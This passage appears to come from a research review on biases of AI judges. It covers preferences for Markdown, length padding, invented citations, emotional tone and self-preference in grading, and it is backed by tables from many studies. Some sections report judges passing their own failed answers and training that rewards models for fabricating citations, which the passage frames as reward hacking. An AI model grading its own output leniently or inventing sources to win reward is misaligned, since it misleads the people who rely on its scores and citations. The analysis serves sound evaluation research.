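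The percentages understate Llama's preference. Llama chose Markdown for 73% of these pairs and prose for only 3%, and called most of the rest ties. The two people always chose one or the other. On the scale from −1 to 1, Llama scores +0.70 on this sample and the people score about +0.13, the same as GPT-4o.

The check used only two human raters, and their 57% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Given that margin, the two Gemini models and Claude are still well above the human rate, but Llama is only just above it. The sample is also too small to compare people and judges topic by topic, which would show whether the judges' preference for formatted mathematics is a bias or sound judgment. The check does support the narrower claim that, across a mix of topics, these judges prefer Markdown more consistently than the two raters did.

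### Why the results on length disagree

Three recent measurements of length bias seem to conflict. Soumik found that several judges favored longer answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalized a good answer when padding made it longer. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, including all five that Soumik tested.

The tests do not look for the same thing:

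| Test | What the judge compares | If it likes padding | If it dislikes padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | an answer with and without a repeated list | it fails | it passes |
| Soumik | a longer and a shorter version of one answer | positive score | negative score |
| Lukassen and colleagues, worse answer padded | two different answers | verdicts move to the worse answer | almost nothing changes |
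| Lukassen and colleagues, better answer padded | two different answers | almost nothing changes | verdicts move to the worse answer |
| *Reliability without Validity* | ordinary benchmark answers | higher correlation, mixed with quality | lower correlation, mixed with quality |

Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had been instructed to pad with redundant phrases but no new information. In the item about the price of a pen, the padded version of the better answer says that the magazine is, "interestingly enough", half the price of the book, and then states the result twice. The prompt told the judges not to let length influence the evaluation. The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer.

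| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scores padded answers higher, as it did in the padded-list test, while the judges of 2026 score them lower. Padding hardly changes GPT-4o's scores, which agrees with Soumik's score of −0.04. The results of the two experiments are therefore more consistent than they first seem, because the direction of the bias differs between judges and seems to have reversed between generations. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favor longer answers in Soumik's test, but its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores padded ones lower. The prompts also changed, though, and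 an instruction to ignore length might make a capable judge overcorrect, although GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored padded answers higher when given the same instruction.

It is less clear whether the recent judges are making a mistake. Both answers in these pairs are correct, and the better one is better mainly because it is clearer. Padding makes it somewhat less clear, so a judge that rates the padded version lower could be applying the guideline correctly. To change its verdict, however, the judge has to conclude that the padded explanation is now worse than the rambling one.

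The quality of the padding may matter as well as its length, because the 2026 judges tended to change their verdicts on the same items. When one judge stopped preferring an answer once it was padded, another did the same 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict. Either some paddings are clumsier than others, or some pairs were close to begin with. Nobody has had people grade the padded pairs, so the median judge's drop from 97% to 85% is only an upper limit on the harm.

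The typed decision models were less affected. Their median accuracy fell from 99% to 94% when the better answer was the padded one, and only three of the eight count as biased.

### Is a correlation near zero plausible?

*Reliability without Validity* measured length bias on unedited answers. For each judge, it computed the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict over 2,391 MT-Bench pairs. The 21 correlations lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The paper concludes that people who validate judges no longer need to prioritize length bias when they use a standard pairwise prompt, but it warns against applying the result to other prompts or measures.

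A plain correlation can't separate length from quality. If better answers tend to be longer, a judge that ignores length will still pick the longer answer more often than not, because it picks the better one. The paper takes its measure from Dubois and colleagues, but it uses a correlation, which lacks their regression's terms for how good each model is.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. The judges in the study agreed with human labels on roughly 84% of the pairs for which people had a preference. Suppose the longer answer is the better one in 60% of pairs. A judge that picks the better answer 84% of the time then picks the longer one in

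0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16 = 56.8% of pairs.

If length is recorded only as which answer is longer, the correlation is 2 × 0.568 − 1, or about 0.14, more than ten times the largest value in the study. For it to fall to 0.01, the longer answer would have to be better in only 50.7% of pairs. That seems unlikely on MT-Bench, which compares models of very different strength and lists level of detail among its criteria. The other possibility is that each of the 21 judges penalizes length by just enough to cancel its natural link with quality, which seems even less likely.

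The values are also too close to zero for chance. With 2,391 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02. Even if length had nothing to do with either quality or the verdicts, around 60% of judges should land further from zero than 0.0103. None of the 21 did. (The judges graded the same pairs, so their errors are not independent, but they disagreed often enough that the values should still have spread out more than this.)

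The near-zero correlations may result from how they were calculated. The study showed each pair in both orders. Suppose answer A is 100 words longer than answer B, and a judge picks A both times. Its verdicts are "first" in one order and "second" in the other. If the calculation reverses the sign of the length difference when the order is reversed, both verdicts count as choosing the longer answer. If it keeps the difference at +100, the two verdicts cancel out, and every consistent judge gets a correlation near zero, however strongly it favors long answers. Only pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order would affect the result. About one pair in ten changed, which would produce correlations of roughly the size the paper reports. This is a guess that could be checked against the raw verdicts. Until then, the near-zero correlations are weak evidence about length bias in either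 direction, and the experiments with edited answers deserve more weight.

### Formatting decides close calls

Soumik's formatting pairs differ only in layout, so they show how judges break ties and not whether formatting would rescue a bad answer. The toy model gives an idea of how far apart the two can be. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never declared a tie, its score of +0.76 would mean that Markdown won 88% of the equal pairs, which corresponds to a formatting weight of about 2. Now let the formatted answer be worse on the criteria:

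| How much worse the formatted answer is | Wins without formatting | Wins with formatting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal) | 50% | 88% |
| 1 (slightly worse) | 27% | 73% |
| 5 (clearly worse) | 1% | 5% |

The same weight reverses most verdicts between answers of nearly equal quality and almost none between a good answer and a bad one.

Some of Soumik's other results suggest that formatting does not regularly override quality. The five judges also graded 200 items from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83.5% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 74%, GPT-4o 73% and Llama 66.5%. The two Gemini models did best even though they had the strongest preference for Markdown. However, five judges is a small sample, and the appeal of the worse answers in LLMBar does not come specifically from headings and lists.

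Even a cue that only breaks ties can matter, because ties are common. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the human label was a tie in 97. Gemini 2.5 Pro declared only 12 ties in the whole sample, so it picked a winner in at least 85 of the comparisons that humans had labeled ties. Layout is an obvious candidate for what decided those verdicts.

As a rough example of how this could affect a ranking, take two models of equal quality, one of which always uses Markdown. Suppose their answers are equally good in 24% of comparisons, the formatted answer wins 88% of those, and the models split the rest equally. The formatted model then wins 38% + 21% = 59% of all comparisons, so it would rank clearly higher even though no judge ever preferred a worse answer to a better one.

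### When the judge can't see the difference

A study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, seems to contradict this account. They tested judges that score proposals for scientific research. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, by making the text wordier, more visionary, more confident or more insistent on its novelty. Others changed the substance, by removing supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding real information. A few combined weak substance with persuasive writing. Two annotators checked a sample of the restyled ideas and found that about 93% had kept their scientific content.

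The judges scored each variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity three times: without any literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for the particular idea. A strong idea in plain language outscored a weak idea in persuasive language in only 55% of pairs, averaged over the four general-purpose judges and the three settings. The lowest figure was 1%, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the highest was 94%, for Qwen3.5-4B, both without literature.

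Read with the paper's title in mind, this looks like style overriding substance on a large scale. Three details make that reading doubtful.

The measure requires the strong idea to score strictly higher, so ties count as failures. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, got 0% in the setting with papers from the same field. It also got 0% at separating strong from weak ideas in general, and its scores barely changed with style. It gave nearly everything the same score, so its 0% results reflect ties rather than a preference for style.

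The general-purpose judges also did no better when the weaker idea had no persuasive packaging. The study's second measure uses pairs that differ in substance, such as an idea with and without a logical flaw, and in most of them the weaker version gets no extra packaging. The judges scored the stronger idea higher in 50% of these pairs, compared with 55% when the weak idea was packaged persuasively. The two measures use different pairs, so the gap means little. But if persuasive writing were the main reason for the failures, the judges should have done much better without it.

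Third, the formula for the study's index of style bias subtracts the plain version's score twice, and the two terms cancel. This leaves the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled idea and a neutral paraphrase. Because an absolute difference is never negative, random variation in the scores also raises the index, and the formula doesn't correct for it. The index was highest for clarity (1.19), followed by feasibility (0.70). Clarity is a property of the writing, so a judge that gives a wordy version a different clarity score may be following the guideline correctly.

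The better explanation is that most of these judges could not reliably tell a strong idea from a weak one. Style then has little to override, and it decides pairs that differ greatly in quality but look the same to the judge. Answer order similarly has more influence when a judge can't work out which answer is correct. The claim that formatting only breaks ties is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the judge's assessment determines what counts as a tie.

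The study is a limited test of formatting because it varied rhetoric and wordiness rather than headings or bold type. All six judges were also open models, four of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though size doesn't fully explain the results, since the smallest judge did best. In an earlier test that Lukassen and colleagues cite, the typed decision model Jev did not prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the worse answer had more elaborate writing, which shows that style can sometimes override quality.

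Style had a moderate practical effect on idea selection. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas and then changed only their style, about 5% of the top 5 and 16% of the top 30 changed. A laboratory funding the top 30 would replace roughly five of them because of wording.

### Shifts that never flip a verdict

When a judge returns a score, counting changed verdicts misses part of the effect. Lukassen and colleagues saw this in the probabilities of the typed decision models. Padding lowered the probability of the better answer by 0.06 for the median model and by 0.16 for Jev. In 21% of the cases where the verdict stayed the same, the probability still moved by more than 0.10. These shifts don't show up in a benchmark that counts wins, but they do affect training, where the score is the reward.

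Cues such as length and layout also have more opportunity to affect scores in training than in a benchmark, because training often compares several answers by one model to the same prompt. If all the answers are correct, they don't differ in accuracy, so any difference in score comes from these other cues. A model could therefore learn a judge's formatting preferences from the prompts it already answers well.

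## Invented citations, confident wording and emotional tone

Authority bias is a judge's tendency to give an answer more or less credit because it cites a source, regardless of the source's quality. It is harder to assess than a preference for headings or padding, because a source can be real evidence that an answer is true, and a judge that sees only the prompt can't look the source up. An answer deserves no extra credit for citing the invented sources that experimenters use, but it is less clear whether it deserves to lose credit for citing them.

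### A book, a link and a quotation

In CALM's test, GPT-4-Turbo makes up a source for an answer, and the experimenters add it in parentheses at the end. The source can be a book with a page number, a web address or a quotation from a famous politician or scientist. In the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, one question lists the stages of a bird's life and asks for the last one. One version of the answer, that the bird leaves its nest, cites page 142 of *The Journey of Avian Life*, and another cites a 1994 interview with Nelson Mandela.

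In the original 2024 test, Ye and colleagues used 150 items from the preference set. The judges kept between 66% (ChatGPT) and 87% (Claude-3.5) of their verdicts after the citation appeared. Subtracting these rates from each judge's consistency rate leaves about 24 extra changed verdicts per 100 for ChatGPT, 14 for GPT-4o, 5 for Claude-3.5 and 1 for GPT-4-Turbo. These figures are approximate because the consistency rates cover all 439 items in the set. Web addresses had the least effect. In the paper's case study, the judge gave the citation as a reason for its choice.

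A robustness rate counts verdict changes both toward and away from the cited answer, so it can't show that judges trust citations, though this result is commonly summarized that way. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most citations in CALM's released file belong to other items, so an answer about birds might cite a book on something else. They generated new citations that match the answers. With these, GPT-4o had an excess of 12 to 14, much as in CALM, but its verdicts moved away from the cited answer, so CALM's figure for GPT-4o may have measured distrust of citations.

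### False answers with references

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations can make a judge choose a false answer. They took 500 items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had Llama-3.3-70B add invented citations and academic jargon to each wrong answer without changing its claim. For example, one question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper by Sokolov et al. to claim that phones die.

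Under the guideline, the judge had to focus on factual correctness and pick the correct answer, and could not declare a tie. Two further tests used the same approach. One made wrong answers sound certain, and the other used math problems and gave the wrong solutions a professional layout, with typeset equations, step headings and a boxed result. The last three columns show how often each judge chose the correct answer.

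| Test | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | invented citations, jargon | plain or casual | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Confidence | "indisputable fact" | plain or hedged | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Formatting | textbook layout | plain text | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

Gemma's score of 51% is close to chance. But a judge that always followed the citations would score 0%, so Gemma wasn't simply following them.

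One answer in the authority test is true and the other false, so a wrong verdict could mean either that the fake citation swayed the judge or that the judge didn't know the truth. The paper doesn't report how the judges did on the original answers, but the confidence test, which draws on the same benchmark, provides a rough baseline. Judges rarely chose the false answer there. Their accuracy was 20 to 42 points lower in the authority test, and ignorance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. When Claude Opus 4.6 later reviewed its 106 wrong verdicts, it typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false.

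It is less clear which part of the rewriting caused the harm. According to the paper's main text, the correct answers stayed plain, but according to its appendix, Llama also made them sound casual or unsure. One of these answers denies a link between vaccines and autism, then adds "not totally sure though". Hedging can't be the main cause, because hedged answers did little harm in the confidence test.

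The citations can also change what an answer claims. "Phones die" is a claim about phones, while "Sokolov et al. documented that phones die" is also a claim about a paper, which the judge has no way to check. In the vaccine item, the question is what link Wakefield's paper in the *Lancet* confirmed, and the false answer is that Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism. The cited paper is real, although it was fraudulent and the journal later retracted it, and the false answer is close to a fair description of its contents. Nobody has counted how many of the 500 items have this problem.

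Unlike pairs with identical content, the formatting test can show how often a polished layout rescues a wrong solution. Even if the layout caused every error, this happened in only 2% to 9% of cases, which fits the view that formatting mostly breaks ties. Citations may have done so much more damage than layout or a confident tone because a judge can redo a sum but has only its memory to check a fact, and a citation looks like evidence that its memory is wrong.

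### Better answers that lose because of a citation

Lukassen and colleagues added each of the three kinds of citation to the worse answer and then to the better one. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
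| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| *Median judge of 2026* | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| *Median typed decision model* | 66% | 81% | 41% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded citations. The five language-model judges of 2026 heavily penalized answers with invented ones. The median judge chose the better answer 67% of the time when it had no citation and 31% of the time when it had an invented one. All five judges count as biased when the citation is on the better answer, with an excess of 26 to 35.

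The typed decision models reacted in the same direction but less strongly. With the citation on the better answer, their accuracy ranged from 33% for Perplexity Decider to 57% for Clef Flash, and seven of the eight count as biased. A high probability protected verdicts only partly, as the citation reversed about 14% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

Quotations did the most harm in both groups, perhaps because they are the easiest to recognize as fake, as when Mandela is quoted on nesting.

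### Why the two results point in opposite directions

In one experiment citations helped false answers win, and in the other they made better answers lose. The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Yin and colleagues | Lukassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | common misconceptions | user requests, including code and role play |
| The two answers | one true, one false | one preferred, one rejected |
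| Citation | part of the sentence, with jargon | added in parentheses at the end |
| The other answer | rewritten too | unchanged |
| Guideline | factual correctness | the six MT-Bench factors |
| Explanation before the verdict | not allowed | required from language-model judges |
| Verdicts without the cue | not reported | collected twice |

Only Yin and colleagues can show that a citation makes a judge prefer a false answer to a true one, because only their pairs include a false answer. Their design can't show how much of the effect comes from the citation alone. Lukassen and colleagues change only the citation and compare each verdict with the judge's earlier one, so they can measure the direction and size of the effect. But even without a citation, their judges agreed with the dataset's labels only about two-thirds of the time, so many of the verdicts that changed may have been on pairs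 that were nearly tied.

How the citations look probably matters too. "In their 2021 paper, Sokolov et al. documented" reads like ordinary academic prose. A book reference looks odd after a remark about a bird leaving its nest, and it would look absurd after a line of role play.

The experiments also have no judge in common, and models do react to citations in different ways. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, showed seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none, and counted how often the models got the claim wrong. This isn't a judging task, but it separates trust from distrust better than either experiment above:

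- On true claims, an invented citation raised the error rate of every model, by 3 to 22 points. The models became more likely to deny something true.
- On false claims, it lowered the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini by about 7 to 14 points. These models seem to have become warier of any claim with a citation.
- Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini instead made more errors on false claims too, by up to 5 points.

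The split between model families fits the judging results fairly well. Another Gemma model was the most easily misled in the test by Yin and colleagues, and recent Claude and GPT models penalized citations in the rerun. Claude Opus 4.6 fits less well, since it still chose the cited falsehood about one time in five. No one has run the same judge through both designs to show how much of the conflict comes from the judges and how much from the citations.

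The word "authority" may be misleading here. Khurana and colleagues also varied the prestige of the invented journals and found almost no difference between an elite journal and an obscure one. By contrast, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o favored answers explicitly labeled as written by an expert, although in the rerun it penalized invented citations. Judges may penalize such citations because the references look doubtful, rather than because they appeal to authority.

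### When distrust is sound

The recent judges are arguably right, because accuracy is one of the six factors in the guideline and a reference to a nonexistent book is a false statement. If two answers are otherwise about equal, the one without the false statement should win.

Language models also invent references often enough to justify suspicion. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a test of twelve open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The questions were deliberately hard, and a third had no correct citation, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Naboulsi also collects earlier estimates, which range from 17% for some legal research tools to 55% for GPT-3.5.

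But a high rate of fake citations doesn't by itself make a citation a bad sign. By Bayes' rule, seeing one should change a judge's opinion as follows:

odds that the answer is better, after seeing the citation = odds before × (how often better answers carry such a citation / how often worse answers do)

If good and bad answers carry doubtful citations equally often, the fraction is 1 and the citation is no evidence about the rest of the answer. For the median judge of 2026, a citation on the better answer cut that answer's odds from about 2 to 1 (67% against 33%) to about 0.45 to 1 (31% against 69%), a factor of roughly 4.5. With the citation on the worse answer, the same calculation gives a factor of 4. On average, the judges therefore acted as if worse answers were at least four times as likely to carry such a citation. That might be true of some collections of answers, but nobody has measured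 it, and it is a strong assumption to apply to every pair.

When Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about each of the six factors separately, a fake citation on the better answer lowered that answer's probability of winning by 0.14 on accuracy, 0.14 on relevance and 0.12 on creativity. A fake citation is a reason to doubt an answer's accuracy, but it hardly makes the answer less creative. The models therefore seem to penalize the answer as a whole more than they judge its reliability.

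To distrust the right citations, a judge also has to tell fake references from real ones, and models have been bad at this. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented references as nearly indistinguishable from real ones without an independent check. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search classified 50 real and 50 invalid references with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than guessing. The best model caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 88% of the real ones. A judge that did the same would score well on any test that uses only invented citations.

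### What real citations would add

A better test would attach three kinds of source, one at a time, to the same answer: a real one that supports it, a real one on an unrelated subject and an invented one. If the answer loses votes only with the unrelated and invented sources, the penalty is justified. If it loses just as many with the supporting source, the judge is penalizing citation itself, even in honest answers that cite supporting evidence.

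Khurana and colleagues come close to this for single claims. In six of the seven models, real citations also raised errors on true claims, by up to 16 points. But about half of their citations came from a different field than the claim, and all the real citations for general-knowledge claims came from papers on law, science or medicine. A real paper on the wrong subject is a fair reason to doubt a claim, so the result is inconclusive.

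Evidence from ordinary answers suggests that judges don't always reject citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, all citing papers from a search system. Four open models judged the pairs without access to the papers. The study measured the variety of an answer's sources by their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites a single paper four times scores 0.

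With length and the number of citations held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A higher number of citations made no clear difference with Gemma and Qwen, but lowered the chance of winning by 2.1 points with Llama and by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained specifically as a judge.

These results don't contradict the rerun. Every answer had citations, so Hou and colleagues compared answers with more citations to answers with fewer. Their prompt also named "appropriate use of citations" as a criterion, so the judges were following the guideline when they considered citations. Answers with more variety may also be better in ways the regression doesn't capture.

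A judge that can't check sources causes problems in training whether it rewards citations or penalizes them. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of later training stages 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more. A reward like that would encourage a model to invent references, while a reward from the 2026 judges might teach it to leave references out, including real ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) raises the concern that a judge that reads only the final text of a research idea can reward the idea for hiding the prior work it builds on.

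### Emotional tone

Emotional tone had the largest effect of any cue in the rerun. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to math and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing their conclusions. One angry version begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer had the emotional tone, the median 2026 language-model judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, and the median typed decision model's fell from 99% to 42%. Adding the tone to the worse answer changed almost nothing, because the judges already rejected that answer.

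A cheerful tone changed the fewest verdicts. The median judge of 2026 kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer was given a cheerful tone, but only 20% to 25% when the tone was angry, sad or fearful. Ye and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2024, so this bias has persisted in newer judges, while position bias has largely disappeared.

It is unclear how much of this is bias, for the same reason as with padding. The better answer's main advantage is its clarity, and the rewriting may reduce it. An outburst in the middle of a calculation can make it harder to follow, and an insult makes an answer less helpful. The judges also tended to reject the same rewrites, so some rewrites may have damaged more than the tone. When one 2026 language-model judge changed its verdict, another did so 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict.

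Lost clarity probably does not explain the whole effect. When Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about accuracy alone, the emotional version's probability of winning still fell by 0.25, almost as much as when they asked about helpfulness, even though its conclusion had not changed. Separating the effects of tone and clarity would require rewrites that human readers find equally clear.

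## Judges that grade their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of other models in its family, higher than their quality warrants. It matters whenever a model grades a benchmark it competes in or supplies the reward for its own training.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) ran 8,000 blind comparisons between definitions from five English dictionaries and four language models, with the same four models as judges. Judges favored their own definitions by up to 73.3 percentage points. But definitions have no answer key, so it's unclear how much of that gap reflects better definitions. Judges may also like the way models write in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026)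 reports such a preference, with no detectable extra preference for the judge's own text.

### Recognition and familiarity

Two early studies proposed different explanations for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that judges could recognize their own news summaries, and that the judges with the strongest self-preference were also the best at recognizing them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) pointed to familiarity instead. They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words in a text. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model favors likely words when generating it. In their tests, judges gave low-perplexity answers higher ratings than people did, whether or not the judges had written them.

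If recognition drives the bias, a judge should favor its own answers much more than those of a closely related model. If familiarity drives it, the judge should favor the related model's answers too.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Neither study could show how much of the preference was deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with known answers: math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, the right verdict was known.

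Better models picked their own answers more often, and the choice was usually justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on the math problems, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 1,000 comparisons. The judge's own answer is right in 960 of them, and it votes for itself in 950 of those. Its answer is wrong in the other 40, and it votes for itself in 34 of those. Then 97% of its votes for itself are justified (950 of 984), although it votes for itself in 85% of the comparisons where its answer is wrong.

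A model may vote for its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to having written it. If it made a mistake in a calculation, it may repeat the mistake when judging, and another author's answer with the same mistake would then look right too.

### Passing one's own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked whether rubric marking prevents the bias. Twelve models wrote answers and then marked everyone's answers, one criterion at a time. The main measure looks only at criteria that an answer fails:

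ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes)

A lenient judge passes many failed answers from every model, which raises both shares. The ratio exceeds 1 only if the judge is more lenient with its own answers than with others'. The table gives examples from three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
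|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 |
| IFEval | Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| IFEval | GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| HealthBench | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.90 |
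| HealthBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Each judge's ratio is the share of its own failures that it passed, divided by the share of other models' failures that it passed. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failures of its own, of which it passed 7, and the interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Some of the low ratios could not have been much higher. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of other models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed every failure of its own.

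In LiveCodeBench, the judge reads a program and decides whether it would pass a particular test. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its marks correct, but it also had by far the largest ratio, partly because it was so accurate. It almost never passed other models' failures, so the ratio's denominator was close to zero. A judge that passed half of other models' failures could not get a ratio above 2.

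The ratio exaggerates the practical effect. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and as judge GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures. That is a large share (38%), but it would raise GPT-5's score by only about 2 percentage points, from about 94% to 96% at most.

GPT-5's mistakes may be so subtle that any judge would miss them, but this seems to explain only part of the effect. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs failed. The ratio fell to 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B and 5.5 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests, but both intervals stay above 3.

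### Medical answers without an answer key

HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria require judgment, so no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as their reference.

GPT-5 marked its own failed answers as passing about one and a half times as often as those of unrelated models, while both Llama judges and Claude 4.5 Haiku graded their own answers more harshly. With each judge's general leniency subtracted, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11 too many.

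Self-preference accounts for only part of Gemma's 11 points, because six other judges, including those from the Llama and Qwen families, also overrated its answers by 3 to 5 points. The problem with GPT-5's bonus is that it is measured against other models' opinions. GPT-5 had the highest score of the twelve on this benchmark, so it may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the majority.

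In a regression on the individual marks, judges favored themselves most in conversations about communication, where the odds of wrongly favoring an answer rose 6.5 times as much as usual when the answer was the judge's own. That estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 1.1 to 38. The factor was about 2 for emergency referrals and global health. Negative criteria, which name a fault such as "is overly verbose", had a small effect (1.08).

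However, these topics describe the conversation, not what the criterion requires. The regression also showed no clear difference in self-preference between kinds of criteria, including accuracy, completeness, communication quality and instruction following. It therefore doesn't support a simple rule that self-preference affects subjective criteria but not factual ones.

### The same answer, ranked by its author and by others

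Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the need for an answer key by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without names and in random order. For every answer, the measure is:

self-preference = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

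Both terms concern the same text, so an answer gets no credit for its quality. The ranks in the table are approximations calculated from the paper's mean ranks and win rates.

| Judge | Average rank others gave its answers | Average rank it gave them | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
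| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, while Sol ranked them close to the best. Claude Opus 5 looks much less biased, but the other judges already placed its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much.

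The effect was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 places, when the same models ranked simulated consultations with patients. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so both results show only how much a judge disagreed with the other seven models, and that judge could be the one that is right.

### Names matter little, families matter a lot

On 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking with each answer's author shown. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four judges scored cybersecurity plans with and without the judge's own name attached, and the average change in score was zero. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels do bias verdicts, so the effect seems to depend on the setup.

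A judge can favor answers labeled with its own name only if it knows that name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated positive words with their own names and companies, but that this preference disappeared when researchers queried them through APIs, where the models were often unsure which model they were.

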